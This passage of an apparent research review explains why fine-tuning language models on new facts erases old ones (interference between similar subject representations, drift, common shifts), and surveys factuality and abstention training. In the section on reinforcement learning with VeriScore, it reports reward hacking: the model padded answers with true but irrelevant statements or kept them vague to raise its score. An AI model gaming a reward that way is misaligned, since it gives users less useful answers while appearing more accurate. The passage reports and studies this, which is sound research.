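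They favour interference as the explanation. On this view, old facts are at risk in proportion to their key overlap with the new ones, which is the similarity between the representations of their subjects. The one-layer sketch showed this for Bergadena and Milan, and the interference view extends it to facts in general. Many new facts should therefore do little damage if their subjects are unlike any the model has already learned.

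### A million invented cities

To separate the three, Kaplan and colleagues needed sets of new facts that were equally unknown and equal in number but differed in key overlap. They used a single relation, the country a place is in, so that the question and the possible answers stayed the same. They made one set of names, which includes Bergadena, by recombining the first, middle and last tokens of real place names and discarding any that matched a real place. The other set consisted of random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each name a real country at random and trained the 1.5B model on between 1,000 and 1 million of these facts.

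In every condition, the model learned all the new facts and kept at least 90% accuracy on the known facts in its training data. Accuracy on held-out known facts fell 39 points from its peak during training when the model learned a million facts about city-like names, but it never fell more than 4 points when the new facts were about random identifiers, at any scale.

If training on unknown facts taught the model a general habit of answering without basis, or if new facts pushed out old ones for lack of room, both kinds of name should have had that effect.

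A rough calculation also suggests that limited storage isn't the cause. Specifying one of about 200 countries takes just under 8 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li also count the names, which adds about 12 bits per identifier, so a million of these facts take up roughly 20 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store 3 billion bits. The new facts would need less than 1% of that, and even a full model shouldn't lose 39 points of accuracy to make room for a similar number of city-like names. But an experiment on this scale can't show what happens when the new material is large compared with the model's capacity.

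The type of answer hardly affected how much the model forgot. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the million-fact runs with invented country names made from recombined tokens, and then with random labels in place of countries. With all three kinds of answer, accuracy on old facts fell 38 to 41 points when the new facts used city-like names, and about 4 points when they used identifiers.

They also tested whether the damage rises gradually with key overlap. Starting from the city-like names, they replaced one or two tokens with pieces of the kind found in the identifiers, which gave four levels of overlap. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the average cosine similarity between each kind of name and real cities, and the probability that a probe assigned to the name being a city. Then they trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind:

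| Names in the new facts | Cosine with real cities (last layer) | Probe's probability of "city" (layer 27) | Points lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The probe gave real cities a score of 0.91. Kaplan and colleagues took these measurements before fine-tuning the model, so the overlap can't be a by-product of the training that made it get old facts wrong. They also derived the ordering from a simple mathematical model of memory and tracked how the representations of the held-out names drifted during training.

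This is strong evidence that the names matter, but replacing the familiar tokens removes a spelling cue as well as key overlap. Bergadena's spelling hints at a country, as the spelling of real city names often does, while "Loc_fcfb46ee" hints at none. Pairing city-like names with random countries may teach the model to ignore spelling, which could also make it worse at placing real cities. The damage would still spread through similar representations, but the model would have lost a general rule, and its specific memory of Milan might be intact. The graded names don't separate these possibilities, because each replaced token reduces both key overlap and the spelling cue.

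The invented names also represent only part of what fine-tuning adds. Gekhman and colleagues decided against using made-up facts because in most real cases the model already knows the subject and lacks only the fact. It may know that Barack Obama exists, for example, but not where he was born. Giving a real person a false birthplace would not solve the problem, since it might overwrite a fact the model has. The invented cities therefore can't show how much a new fact about a familiar subject disturbs its neighbours.

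### Interference in a much smaller model

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied the same problem in a model small enough to train from scratch, with 8 layers and 44 million parameters. The model first learned the birthplaces, employers and four other attributes of 64,000 invented people. The researchers then fine-tuned it on facts about new people.

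The model's performance on people it had already learned about collapsed within a few hundred steps, and adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing old biographies back into the data (replay) reduced the final loss but didn't prevent the initial drop. Further training on people the model had already learned about caused no collapse, and in one run it raised accuracy on people who appeared rarely in the data from around 50% to nearly 70%. As in the experiments on larger models, the damage came from new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

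Zucchet and colleagues also looked for the part of the network that caused the collapse. Attention patterns changed very little during fine-tuning, which suggested that the feed-forward layers were responsible. The researchers then reproduced the collapse in a network without attention, which had a single hidden layer of 256 units and had learned to match 8,192 random vectors with labels.

This result still fits an explanation based on overlap, although random vectors don't resemble one another the way similar names do. Each vector had only 64 dimensions, so 8,192 of them were too crowded to all be at right angles. The typical cosine between two of them is about 0.125 in size, so a training step on one slightly disturbs many others. Zucchet and colleagues similarly point out that with more people in a network of the same size, the representations of their names would have to move closer together.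 Storage and interference may therefore be less separate than the test with invented cities suggests. A model with 1.5 billion parameters apparently has room to keep a million identifiers away from its real cities, but a smaller or fuller one might not.

The studies differ in when the model loses old facts, and the difference remains unexplained. Gekhman and colleagues, and Kaplan and colleagues, saw old facts disappear while the model was memorising new ones. The small model lost them earlier, when it had learned very little about the new people. A lack of old facts in the fine-tuning data can't fully explain this early loss, because it also occurred with replay, when old facts were included. The small model might have been more fragile because of its size or because it had learned only biographies.

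### Invented answers are a separate question

The test with invented cities is good evidence that a general habit of giving arbitrary answers doesn't explain why the model now misses questions it used to answer correctly. A narrower habit is harder to rule out. The model might learn to give arbitrary answers about things that look like cities and, separately, about strings that begin with "Loc_". Only the first habit would affect answers about Milan, and its effects would look much like interference.

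The test doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues' version of the habit explanation, because their version concerns unfamiliar questions and the held-out facts were ones the model had reliably answered correctly. Challenging it would require asking both fine-tuned models about real places whose country they had never been able to name, and comparing how often each invents an answer. Both would probably do so nearly every time, because all their training examples included an answer.

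The small model had already begun to invent answers during pretraining. Before fine-tuning it, Zucchet and colleagues tested it on people who appeared nowhere in its training data. Early in pretraining, it assigned each possible birthplace or employer a probability roughly equal to its overall frequency, which is the best possible prediction for an unknown person. Once it started to learn facts about individuals, it also began to make confident false predictions about people it had never encountered. It was less confident about them than about the people it knew, so its confidence could help distinguish the two groups.

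## Does drift cause the errors or only accompany them?

The experiments with invented names showed that a model forgets more when new subjects resemble old ones, but not whether the old representations have to move for the answers to go wrong. To look for signs of interference inside the model, Kaplan and colleagues measured how far the representations of held-out place names drifted at layer 14 while the 1.5B model learned 10,000 new facts.

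### What moved during training

The experiment compared three runs. Two used ordinary fine-tuning, one on city-like names and one on random identifiers. The third used city-like names with self-distillation, which penalises the model when its output probabilities depart from those of an earlier snapshot. Mean cosine drift rose to about 0.05 within the first epoch in all three runs. It then stayed near 0.05 in the identifier and self-distillation runs, but climbed to about 0.11 in the ordinary run on city-like names. If every name's representation turned by the same angle, drifts of 0.05 and 0.11 would correspond to about 18 and 27 degrees.

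The 0.05 of drift that all three runs share probably comes from learning the question format and seems mostly harmless. The run on identifiers had this much drift and lost few held-out facts, and in the earlier experiment on real facts, accuracy declined only after the model had learned the format. Still, Kaplan and colleagues suspect that format learning explains the 2 to 3 points that larger models lose even with self-distillation. Two runs can also have the same average drift but move the representation of Milan in different directions.

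Kaplan and colleagues attribute the additional 0.06 to overlap between old and new names. This pattern would be expected whether drift causes forgetting or is only a side effect of training. Training on city-like names changes the weights, and those changes could shift the hidden states and separately cause the errors. The self-distillation run doesn't distinguish between these explanations because its penalty applies to the outputs, so it may prevent the errors directly and reduce drift as a by-product.

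Neighbourhood change reached about 0.07 with ordinary fine-tuning on city-like names and 0.02 with self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the old names rearranged themselves rather than just moving as a block. The measure can't establish this, because it compares cosines, which change even when every hidden state shifts by the same vector. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose cosine is 0.8, although the difference between them is unchanged.

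The average cosine between held-out names, such as Milan, and new names, such as Bergadena, fell by about 0.09 with ordinary fine-tuning and barely changed with self-distillation, so on average training did not pull the held-out names towards the new ones. This is consistent with the one-layer sketch. Bergadena's input overlaps with itself more than with Milan's, so a training step moves Bergadena further and a gap opens between them. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the new names form their own clusters and push nearby old names aside.

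Kaplan and colleagues' measurements of the outputs are harder to interpret. They paired questions about new and old places whose correct answer was the same country. The paired questions shared about 45% of their most probable answer tokens before training, 17% after ordinary fine-tuning and 36% after self-distillation. But the ranking of candidate answers to new questions became more like the original model's ranking for old ones, with the correlation rising from about 0.32 to 0.40. They count both the separation and the convergence as signs of interference. The two measures use different reference points, so the results don't contradict each other, but they give little support to an explanation that fits movement in either direction.

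### Distorted rings

A closer match between distortion and error comes from research on knowledge editing, which calculates a change to the weights that should replace one fact and leave the rest alone. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a 2-layer model on 2,048 invented entities arranged in rings, with facts such as which entity lies two places clockwise from another. The model's hidden states came to form rings as well. The researchers then edited single facts and measured the distortion as

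R = ‖D₁ − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖,

where D₀ and D₁ contain the distances between every pair of entities' representations before and after the edit. Moving all the entities by the same vector leaves R at zero, so this score avoids the problem with cosines.

Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered the model's recall of other facts, by about 22 points on average. Edits that distorted the rings more reduced accuracy more, and the distortion score accounted for about 90% of the variance in the accuracy drop. Nishi and colleagues also replaced correct answers with false ones at varying distances around the ring. When the false answer was one place away, recall fell by only 1.9 points on relations that the editing method was meant to protect. When it was two places away, recall on those relations fell by 66.7 points, and the distortion was about eleven times as large.

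A similar pattern appeared in Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose hidden states for the months form a ring. After 36 false edits about the order of months, the ring was distorted and the model did worse on a general reasoning test. Both effects grew with the distance between the true month and the false one.

Nishi and colleagues argue that varying this distance is close to intervening on the geometry, though they don't claim to have proved causation. A more distant answer presumably also requires a larger change to the weights, which could harm recall in another way. Editing also overwrites facts the model already has, while the invented cities added facts about new subjects. That may be why the choice of answer mattered so much here and hardly at all for Kaplan and colleagues.

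### Forgetting with the representations held still

To explain why overlap predicts forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues treat factual recall as an associative memory, a matrix that turns a subject's representation into an answer. They call the representation of subject x its key, k_x, and write u_y for the direction that raises the logit of answer y. If f(x) is the stored answer for x, the memory is a sum of products, one for each fact:

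W = Σ u_f(x) k_xᵀ.

The logit of answer y to a question about x is then

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x.

If all keys had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, multiplying W by Milan's key would give only the direction for "Italy". Real keys overlap, so the result also includes the answer to every other stored fact, in proportion to how much that fact's key overlaps with Milan's.

Now suppose the model trains on "Bergadena is in Greece". With the standard loss, a training step pushes up the logit of "Greece" by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and pushes down every other answer in proportion to that answer's own probability. For the matrix, this means adding one more product:

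ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ.

Here η is the step size and ū is the average of all answer directions, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Multiplying ΔW by Milan's key gives the effect on a question about Milan:

change in s_y(Milan) = η · [u_y · (u_Greece − ū)] · ρ, where ρ = k_Bergadena · k_Milan.

The bracketed term depends on the answers and on what the model currently predicts for Bergadena. Milan enters the expression only through ρ, the overlap between keys. If the model makes the same predictions for an identifier paired with Greece, that identifier produces an equally strong push, but less of the push reaches Milan because the keys overlap less.

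An invented example shows how much the overlap can matter. Suppose "Italy" leads "Greece" by 2.0 in the logits for Milan, and each update raises "Greece" by 0.05 times the overlap. With an overlap of 0.7, each update adds 0.035, so "Greece" overtakes "Italy" on the 58th update. With an overlap of 0.1, each update adds 0.005, so "Greece" doesn't overtake "Italy" until the 401st.

The example assumes that every update favours Greece and has the same strength. In the experiments, Kaplan and colleagues assigned countries at random, so other updates favour Peru or Japan, and each push weakens as the model learns the fact. They therefore treat the total disturbance mainly as a random fluctuation. Its variance is at most proportional to η²S/d, where d is the number of dimensions and S = Σ ρ² is the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan and all the new subjects. This gives

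probability of forgetting ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) ),

where m is the correct answer's initial lead and g is a decreasing function. Forgetting should increase with the number of new facts, their overlap with the old one and the learning rate. It should decrease when the model was more certain at the start, which fits the larger losses on partly known facts.

The formula correctly orders the four kinds of names in the experiment with 10,000 facts, but it fails when the number of facts varies too. Even the random identifiers had an average cosine of 0.45 with real cities. If these cosines are the overlaps, S is at least 200,000 for a million identifiers, while for 10,000 city-like names it can't exceed 10,000 even if every overlap is 1. The identifiers should therefore have done far more damage, but a million of them caused a drop of no more than 4 points, compared with 10.3 for 10,000 city-like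 names.

The cosine measured in the last layer therefore can't be the overlap that matters. Part of it may come from a component that all names share. Updates through that component would affect every city equally, and their effects would largely cancel when the new answers are spread evenly over the countries. The formula also relies on an upper bound, so the actual fluctuation for identifiers could be much smaller. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative and list its simplifications, such as the assumption that each new fact has a different answer, although countries repeat in their data.

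The most important simplification here is that all keys, the vectors whose drift Kaplan and colleagues measured, stay fixed. Milan's representation doesn't move at all in the derivation, yet the model ends up answering "Greece" because the matrix that reads the representation has changed. In their model, overlap can therefore cause forgetting without drift, which doesn't support the claim that drift is the cause. Drift at layer 14 could still be a side effect, since that hidden state is the output of lower layers, and training changes those layers too.

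### Removing part of the drift

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, come closer to a causal test, because they remove part of the change that training makes and check whether the old answers return. They begin with a similar memory in which every key has a shared part and an individual part:

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i.

The vector μ is the same for all subjects, e_i is specific to subject i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The matrix W₁ turns the key into a hidden state, a normalisation step rescales that state to a fixed length, and a second matrix turns the result into logits. The keys are fixed here as well, but the hidden states can drift because W₁ changes.

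Any two keys overlap by about α, so a training step on new facts moves every old hidden state by roughly the same vector:

Δh ≈ η α ḡ,

where ḡ is the average direction in which the new facts push their own hidden states. This is the one-layer rule for Bergadena and Milan, averaged over many new facts. If the new answers come from the whole range of possible answers, the pushes mostly cancel. If they all come from one region, training pushes every old hidden state towards that region. Palit and colleagues call this movement the common shift.

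They tested the idea in 8-layer transformers trained on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. They split the possible answers for each attribute in half, so that the two groups never shared a birthplace or an employer. Then they fine-tuned the models on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half. In the version with both attention and feed-forward layers, recall of A fell to 53% by step 30. It then climbed back to 93%, although the fine-tuning data never included A, and later declined to 75%. When the new answers came from both halves, recall did not collapse and was still 94% after 1,000 steps.

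The researchers then calculated the average change in the logits after fine-tuning across A's facts about each attribute, and subtracted it. At the point where recall was lowest, this raised it from 53% to 99%, so the individual facts had survived the collapse. Even without the subtraction, 97% of the facts still had the right answer ranked first among the answers in A's half, but answers from the other half now ranked above the right ones.

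The recovery depends on normalisation, which gives each hidden state a fixed length, so a larger common shift shrinks the part that identifies the individual fact. This helps at first, because the model is confidently wrong about the new people and the shift weakens those wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift weakens those too, so training reverses the shift and the old facts reappear. In the small memory model, removing the normalisation step made the collapse permanent.

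At the lowest point in that model, the common shift had also raised the average cosine between old hidden states from 0.06 to 0.54, while their positions relative to one another barely changed. A large neighbourhood change can therefore come mostly from a common shift, and so could the 0.07 that Kaplan and colleagues measured.

Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, on 422 facts drawn from those it had answered correctly in an initial check. They fine-tuned it either on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, or on real products whose manufacturers it didn't know. In this model they edited the weights. The change to any weight matrix can be written as a sum of products like those in the associative memory, ordered by size. A push that all new facts share should dominate the largest product. The researchers removed that product from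 each of 112 matrices, or removed a random one of the same size as a control:

| New facts | Step | Old facts right | Old, largest product removed | Old, random product removed | New facts right | New, largest product removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
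| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

Before fine-tuning, the model got 87% of the old facts right. The removed products made up only about 15% of the squared size of a typical update, yet removing them restored most of the correct answers lost in fine-tuning. It also erased many of the new facts, so the edit might simply have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check this, Palit and colleagues compared the edited model with an unedited version from the stage of ordinary training at which it got equally many new facts right. At 34% of the new facts, the edited model got 88% of the old ones right, compared with 73% for the unedited one.

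This is good evidence that a shared change to the weights caused much of the loss in this model. The evidence that the change acts through drift is stronger in the small transformers. At the lowest point of their collapse, the same edit moved the old hidden states in nearly the same direction as the common shift, with a cosine of 0.97 in the version with feed-forward layers. The OLMo result comes from a single pretrained model, and Palit and colleagues chose new answers that never began with the same token as the old ones.

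Some of the damage also occurs after the hidden state. Recall of old facts recovered to 61% when the researchers froze the second matrix of the memory model during fine-tuning, and to 56% when they trained it. Changes to that matrix therefore contribute to forgetting even when the hidden states stay the same, as Kaplan and colleagues' derivation would suggest.

Steering is another way to intervene on representations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes persona vectors, which are directions in a model's hidden states associated with traits such as a tendency to hallucinate. Researchers can automatically extract a persona vector v from a written description of the trait, then replace the hidden state h with h + αv, where α here is the strength of the steering. A negative α suppresses the trait. Researchers can also add the vector during fine-tuning. If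 the training data would otherwise push the model along v, the added vector supplies that shift, so the weights don't need to change to produce it. The researchers stop adding the vector once training ends.

If a model trained this way hallucinated less than one trained without steering, that would be evidence that the shift along v contributes to false answers. However, a general tendency to make things up is more relevant to invented answers than to forgotten facts. Moving Milan's hidden state away from a hallucination direction might make the model more cautious, but that direction doesn't encode that Milan is in Italy. And even if pushing a model along v makes it hallucinate, ordinary fine-tuning may cause hallucinations in another way.

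### Erased or out of reach?

The recovery of group A shows that a wrong answer doesn't prove the model has lost the fact. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, had found something similar with a simpler test. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. It later recovered only to about 20%.

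Zheng and colleagues then took copies of the model saved throughout this training, retrained each one briefly on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and still 96% for the final copy. Because the two halves didn't overlap, the retraining could not have taught the model the answers it gave in the test. Zheng and colleagues call such losses spurious forgetting. In their view, the model still has the knowledge but has lost the ability to apply it to the task.

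The main direction of variation in the hidden states shifted during the first 150 steps of training on the new people and later shifted back, so it was almost the same at the end as at the beginning. Yet the model answered only about a fifth of the old questions correctly. A measure of drift can therefore return to almost zero while most of the errors remain.

Spurious forgetting of this kind is unlikely to explain the Milan example. Half of the training data in Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment was known facts, so the model kept training on the task and got 99% of those facts right. Its accuracy on held-out facts of the same kind still fell. Palit and colleagues tested something similar in their memory model by including 16 of the 128 old facts in every training batch. This raised the lowest accuracy on the other old facts from 17% to 50%, but raised the final accuracy on them only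 from 54% to 62%. Replaying old facts counteracts a shift shared by all facts but does much less against damage specific to each fact.

The choice of answers supports the same conclusion. In the invented-city experiments, the new facts used the same countries as the old ones and were spread evenly over them, so the new answers didn't occupy a separate region that a common shift could favour. The closest comparison in Palit and colleagues' work is group B, whose answers overlapped with the new ones. In the memory model, B lost accuracy slowly, and subtracting the common shift restored almost none of the lost accuracy. Their successful interventions therefore don't show that Milan's answer could be restored in the same way.

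They attribute this slower loss to changes specific to each fact, which accumulate while the model still gets new facts wrong. When the memory model got one of A's facts wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key about twice as often as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact. This supports Kaplan and colleagues' view that interference comes from similar subjects.

Even gradual damage to individual facts might leave some information recoverable. A model whose most probable answer is now "Greece" may still retain information about Italy that a probe or a different prompt could recover. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that interference may disrupt recall without erasing knowledge. They cite *Inside-Out* (2025), among other work, as showing that models can encode more facts than they express, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) as evidence that reasoning before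 answering can sometimes bring out such facts. But they didn't test whether their own models retained hidden knowledge of the facts they had forgotten. Briefly retraining the models on some old facts wouldn't answer that question either, because their training data already contained thousands of old facts.

### Putting Milan's old representation back

Kaplan and colleagues report drift as an average over the held-out names, so we can't tell whether the model made its errors on the names that drifted most. Comparing drift with errors for each fact would be a useful start. To test whether drift causes the errors, researchers would need to patch hidden states between the original and the fine-tuned model, in both directions, for each forgotten fact.

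If drift at the patched layer causes the errors, patching the original states into the fine-tuned model should restore many of the lost answers, and patching the fine-tuned states into the original model should create similar mistakes. If later layers have overwritten the link between Milan and Italy, neither patch should have much effect. Patches with random displacements of the same size would show whether the direction of the drift matters. Repeating the test in the model trained on identifiers would show whether the shared drift of 0.05 is harmless. A researcher would need to run these tests at several layers.

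Another approach is to prevent the drift during training. Palit and colleagues did this in their memory model by removing the shared component from every update to W₁. The collapse disappeared, and the model still learned the new facts. But after 5,000 steps it recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without the intervention. The common shift had caused the temporary loss, but preventing it did not reduce the lasting loss.

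## What happens when the training is aimed at accuracy or at admitting ignorance?

In the experiments on drift and forgetting, models lost old answers while learning something else. Factuality tuning is fine-tuning meant to make a model's answers more accurate, and abstention training teaches a model to say "I don't know". Both change weights that every input shares, so they could cause drift and forgetting too. But most researchers in this area have measured only outputs, so we can tell whether a model makes fewer false statements, but rarely what happened to its representations.

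### Preferring the answer with fewer false claims

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models to write short biographies and answer medical questions. For each prompt, they sampled several answers, scored them automatically, and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better.

Two scores were tried. The first is the share of an answer's claims that are supported by Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 splits the answer into single claims, and a smaller model checks each one. The second score needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama 1 answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of those answers that agree with the most common one. This measures consistency, so a mistake that Llama 1 repeats every time scores as well as a fact.

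The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b)) ] ),

where a is the preferred answer and b the other one. The model in training gives an answer probability π, and the starting model gives it π₀. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as a becomes more probable relative to b than it was at the start. Nothing in it identifies which claim in b was false.

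The table gives the average number of claims per answer for Llama 2:

| Model | Biographies: correct | Biographies: false | Medical: correct | Medical: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Then DPO, Wikipedia score | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Then DPO, consistency score | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Meta's own chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |

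Tuning on the Wikipedia score cut false claims by about half or more and added correct ones. The consistency score was less reliable. With Llama 1, it raised the number of false claims per medical answer from 6.3 to 6.9, though correct ones rose too. Gains were also smaller when Tian and colleagues applied the Wikipedia score to a chat model that had already been through preference training. False claims fell from 6.4 to 4.1 in biographies but only from 5.5 to 5.3 in medical answers.

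Human fact-checkers confirmed the improvement for Llama 1, where the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 58% to 85%. The main loss was in style. GPT-4 rated the tuned Llama 1 less conversational on 31 of 40 questions, and some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. Tian and colleagues measured only outputs, not internal representations.

### Rewarding answers that contain no errors

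Several groups followed with similar preference training, including Lin and colleagues (2024) with their FLAME method. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) argue that such methods often made answers less informative, led models to abstain too much, or weakened other abilities. They cite Lin and colleagues for a decline in instruction following. In their own experiments, they apply reinforcement learning to Qwen3 4B and 8B, two open reasoning models that had already completed their ordinary training.

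They compared two factual rewards. One is VeriScore, the share of an answer's claims that retrieved documents support. The other is all or nothing. A verifier, Qwen3 32B, compares the whole answer with passages from the web, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The model generates a group of answers to each prompt, and training raises the probability of those that do better than the group:

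advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are free of contradictions, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Those two answers each have an advantage of about 1.7, and the other six each have about −0.6. An answer with one false claim among twenty gets the same −0.6 as an answer that is false throughout.

| Training of Qwen3 8B | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
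|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised, on its most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reinforcement, general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Reinforcement, share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Reinforcement, all or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

In AlpacaEval, a language model compares replies to everyday requests. The 12.5-point loss with VeriScore is a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. The model trained with VeriScore learned to add true but irrelevant statements, or to keep its answers so general that little in them could be wrong. Training for general quality made long answers slightly less accurate, which suggests that the judge gave more weight to detail than to accuracy.

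With the all-or-nothing reward, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, mostly because the model left out false claims. The number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). The model's score on one instruction-following test fell by two points. Chen and colleagues stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of the skill tests, which partly explains why there were no larger losses.

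The DPO result looks weak next to the gains from 2023, but the conditions differed. Chen and colleagues started from a fully trained model and only paired answers whose lengths were within 10% of each other, so the model couldn't just learn to write shorter answers.

Much of the improvement on short questions came from abstention. After training with the all-or-nothing reward, the 8B model declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of the total, while right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, wrong answers fell from 50% to 28% and right answers from about 49% to 44%.

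Those missing right answers don't seem to be forgotten facts. When Chen and colleagues told the model to give its best guess, accuracy was 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, slightly higher than before training. However, these overall scores would stay the same if the model forgot some facts and started getting an equal number of other questions right. Chen and colleagues didn't count forgotten facts separately or measure representations.

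It may seem odd that the model kept answering at all, since "I don't know" contradicts no document and always earns the full reward. The KL penalty explains this. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, and for a single question the best possible distribution is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Right answers and abstentions both have r = 1, so their probabilities grow by the same factor, while wrong answers almost disappear when β is small. Suppose the original model names Milan's country correctly 90% of the time, names the wrong one 9% of the time and abstains 1% of the time. The best distribution is then about 99% right answers and 1% abstentions. For an obscure town, where the original model gives 2% right answers, 88% wrong answers and 10% abstentions, the best distribution is about 17% right answers and 83% abstentions. The reward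 therefore doesn't have to favour right answers over abstentions to keep the model answering questions it usually gets right. These figures are the ideal for each question in isolation, but in practice a model has to generalise from its training questions to others.

In one comparison, the model gave short, uninformative answers with β at 0.001, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. But the main run on the 8B model used 0.001 successfully, so the right setting apparently depends on the model.

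### True answers that teach neglect of the subject

Qwen3 barely changed after supervised training on its own most factual answers. Supervised training on other data can make a model less accurate, even when every answer in the data is true. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that this happens when the facts are little known, because the model learns to guess from the type of question and neglect the question's subject.

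They analyse a network with a single attention layer. Its input is a subject s, such as a person's name, and a token p for the type of question, such as "occupation". The scores for the possible answers are

scores = α · Wφ(s) + (1 − α) · Wφ(p),

where φ gives each token a fixed vector, W is the matrix that stores facts, and α is the share of attention on the subject. How strongly a fact is stored is its salience, φ(a)ᵀWφ(s), which is the score that the subject alone gives to the correct answer a.

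In an invented example, a famous cellist's name gives "cellist" a score of 4, and an obscure cellist's name gives it 2. The question type gives "actor" 1.5, because actors are common in the data. With α at 0.5, "cellist" gets 2.0 for the famous cellist and 1.0 for the obscure one, against 0.75 for "actor", so the model answers correctly for both. With α at 0.3, the "cellist" scores fall to 1.2 and 0.6, while "actor" rises to 1.05. The model now calls the obscure cellist an actor, though W still stores the correct fact.

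Fine-tuning shifts attention towards whichever token contributes more to the training answer. When the fact about the subject has low salience, that is often the question-type token, p. All questions about occupations share p, so training on one obscure person lowers α, the attention to the subject, for everyone. This damage spreads through the words the questions share, unlike interference between similar subjects. Training on well-known facts raises α.

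Ghosal and colleagues tested this on language models with PopQA questions about countries, sports and occupations. They kept only training questions whose answers were "USA", "Soccer" or "Actor", and split them into questions about popular subjects (such as Chrysler's country) and obscure ones (such as Edwin Wallock's occupation). None of the test questions had these answers. Accuracy rose from 20.1% without fine-tuning to 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. Training on obscure subjects presumably helped by teaching the format.

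Each type of question had only one answer in the training data, so a model could answer every training question correctly without reading the subject. This design rewarded guessing unusually well, but it did so for the popular half too, so it can't explain the 7-point difference. On ordinary question sets, training on the less familiar half of the data similarly gave accuracy 4 to 7 points lower than training on the more familiar half. For Llama 7B on history questions, accuracy was 61.4% with the familiar half, 58.8% with all the data and 55.6% with the unfamiliar half.

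Ghosal and colleagues measured attention inside the model, not changes in hidden states. Llama 7B's attention to the subject was higher after training on popular facts than after training on obscure ones, as the theory predicts. The researchers didn't test whether restoring this attention would also restore the answers.

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran, 2023), an earlier Google paper, described a related imbalance. After fine-tuning, models gave rare answers too often if those answers were in the training data, and common answers too seldom if they weren't. Beyond a certain point, this "frequency shock" outweighed the benefits of fine-tuning. Mixing in the original pretraining task and combining models each reduced the harm.

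Later results only partly support the advice to train on well-known facts. Gekhman and colleagues got the best overall accuracy by training on facts that the model answered correctly only some of the time, rather than on the most familiar ones. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on questions about a million random identifiers. All the questions had the same form, so any habit of ignoring the name in the question should have spread to real cities, yet accuracy on those fell by at most 4 points. But the countries were random, so the model could learn them only by using the name. Ignoring the name may never have helped in that experiment, or may have stopped helping once the model began to memorise.

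*Stick to What You Know* (2026) applies the same idea to real instruction data by limiting the training answers to facts the base model can support. *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off* (2025) also finds that training on knowledge that pretraining covered poorly makes answers more informative but less truthful. Its remedy, UNIT, keeps the detail and trains the model to state its uncertainty at the end of a reply.

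### Labels that go out of date

Abstention training goes further by replacing some training answers with "I don't know". In R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, researchers test the model on the training questions before fine-tuning. They keep the training answer where the model is right and replace it where the model is wrong. Kang and colleagues' experiment with randomly chosen questions showed that matching the labels to the model's knowledge matters.

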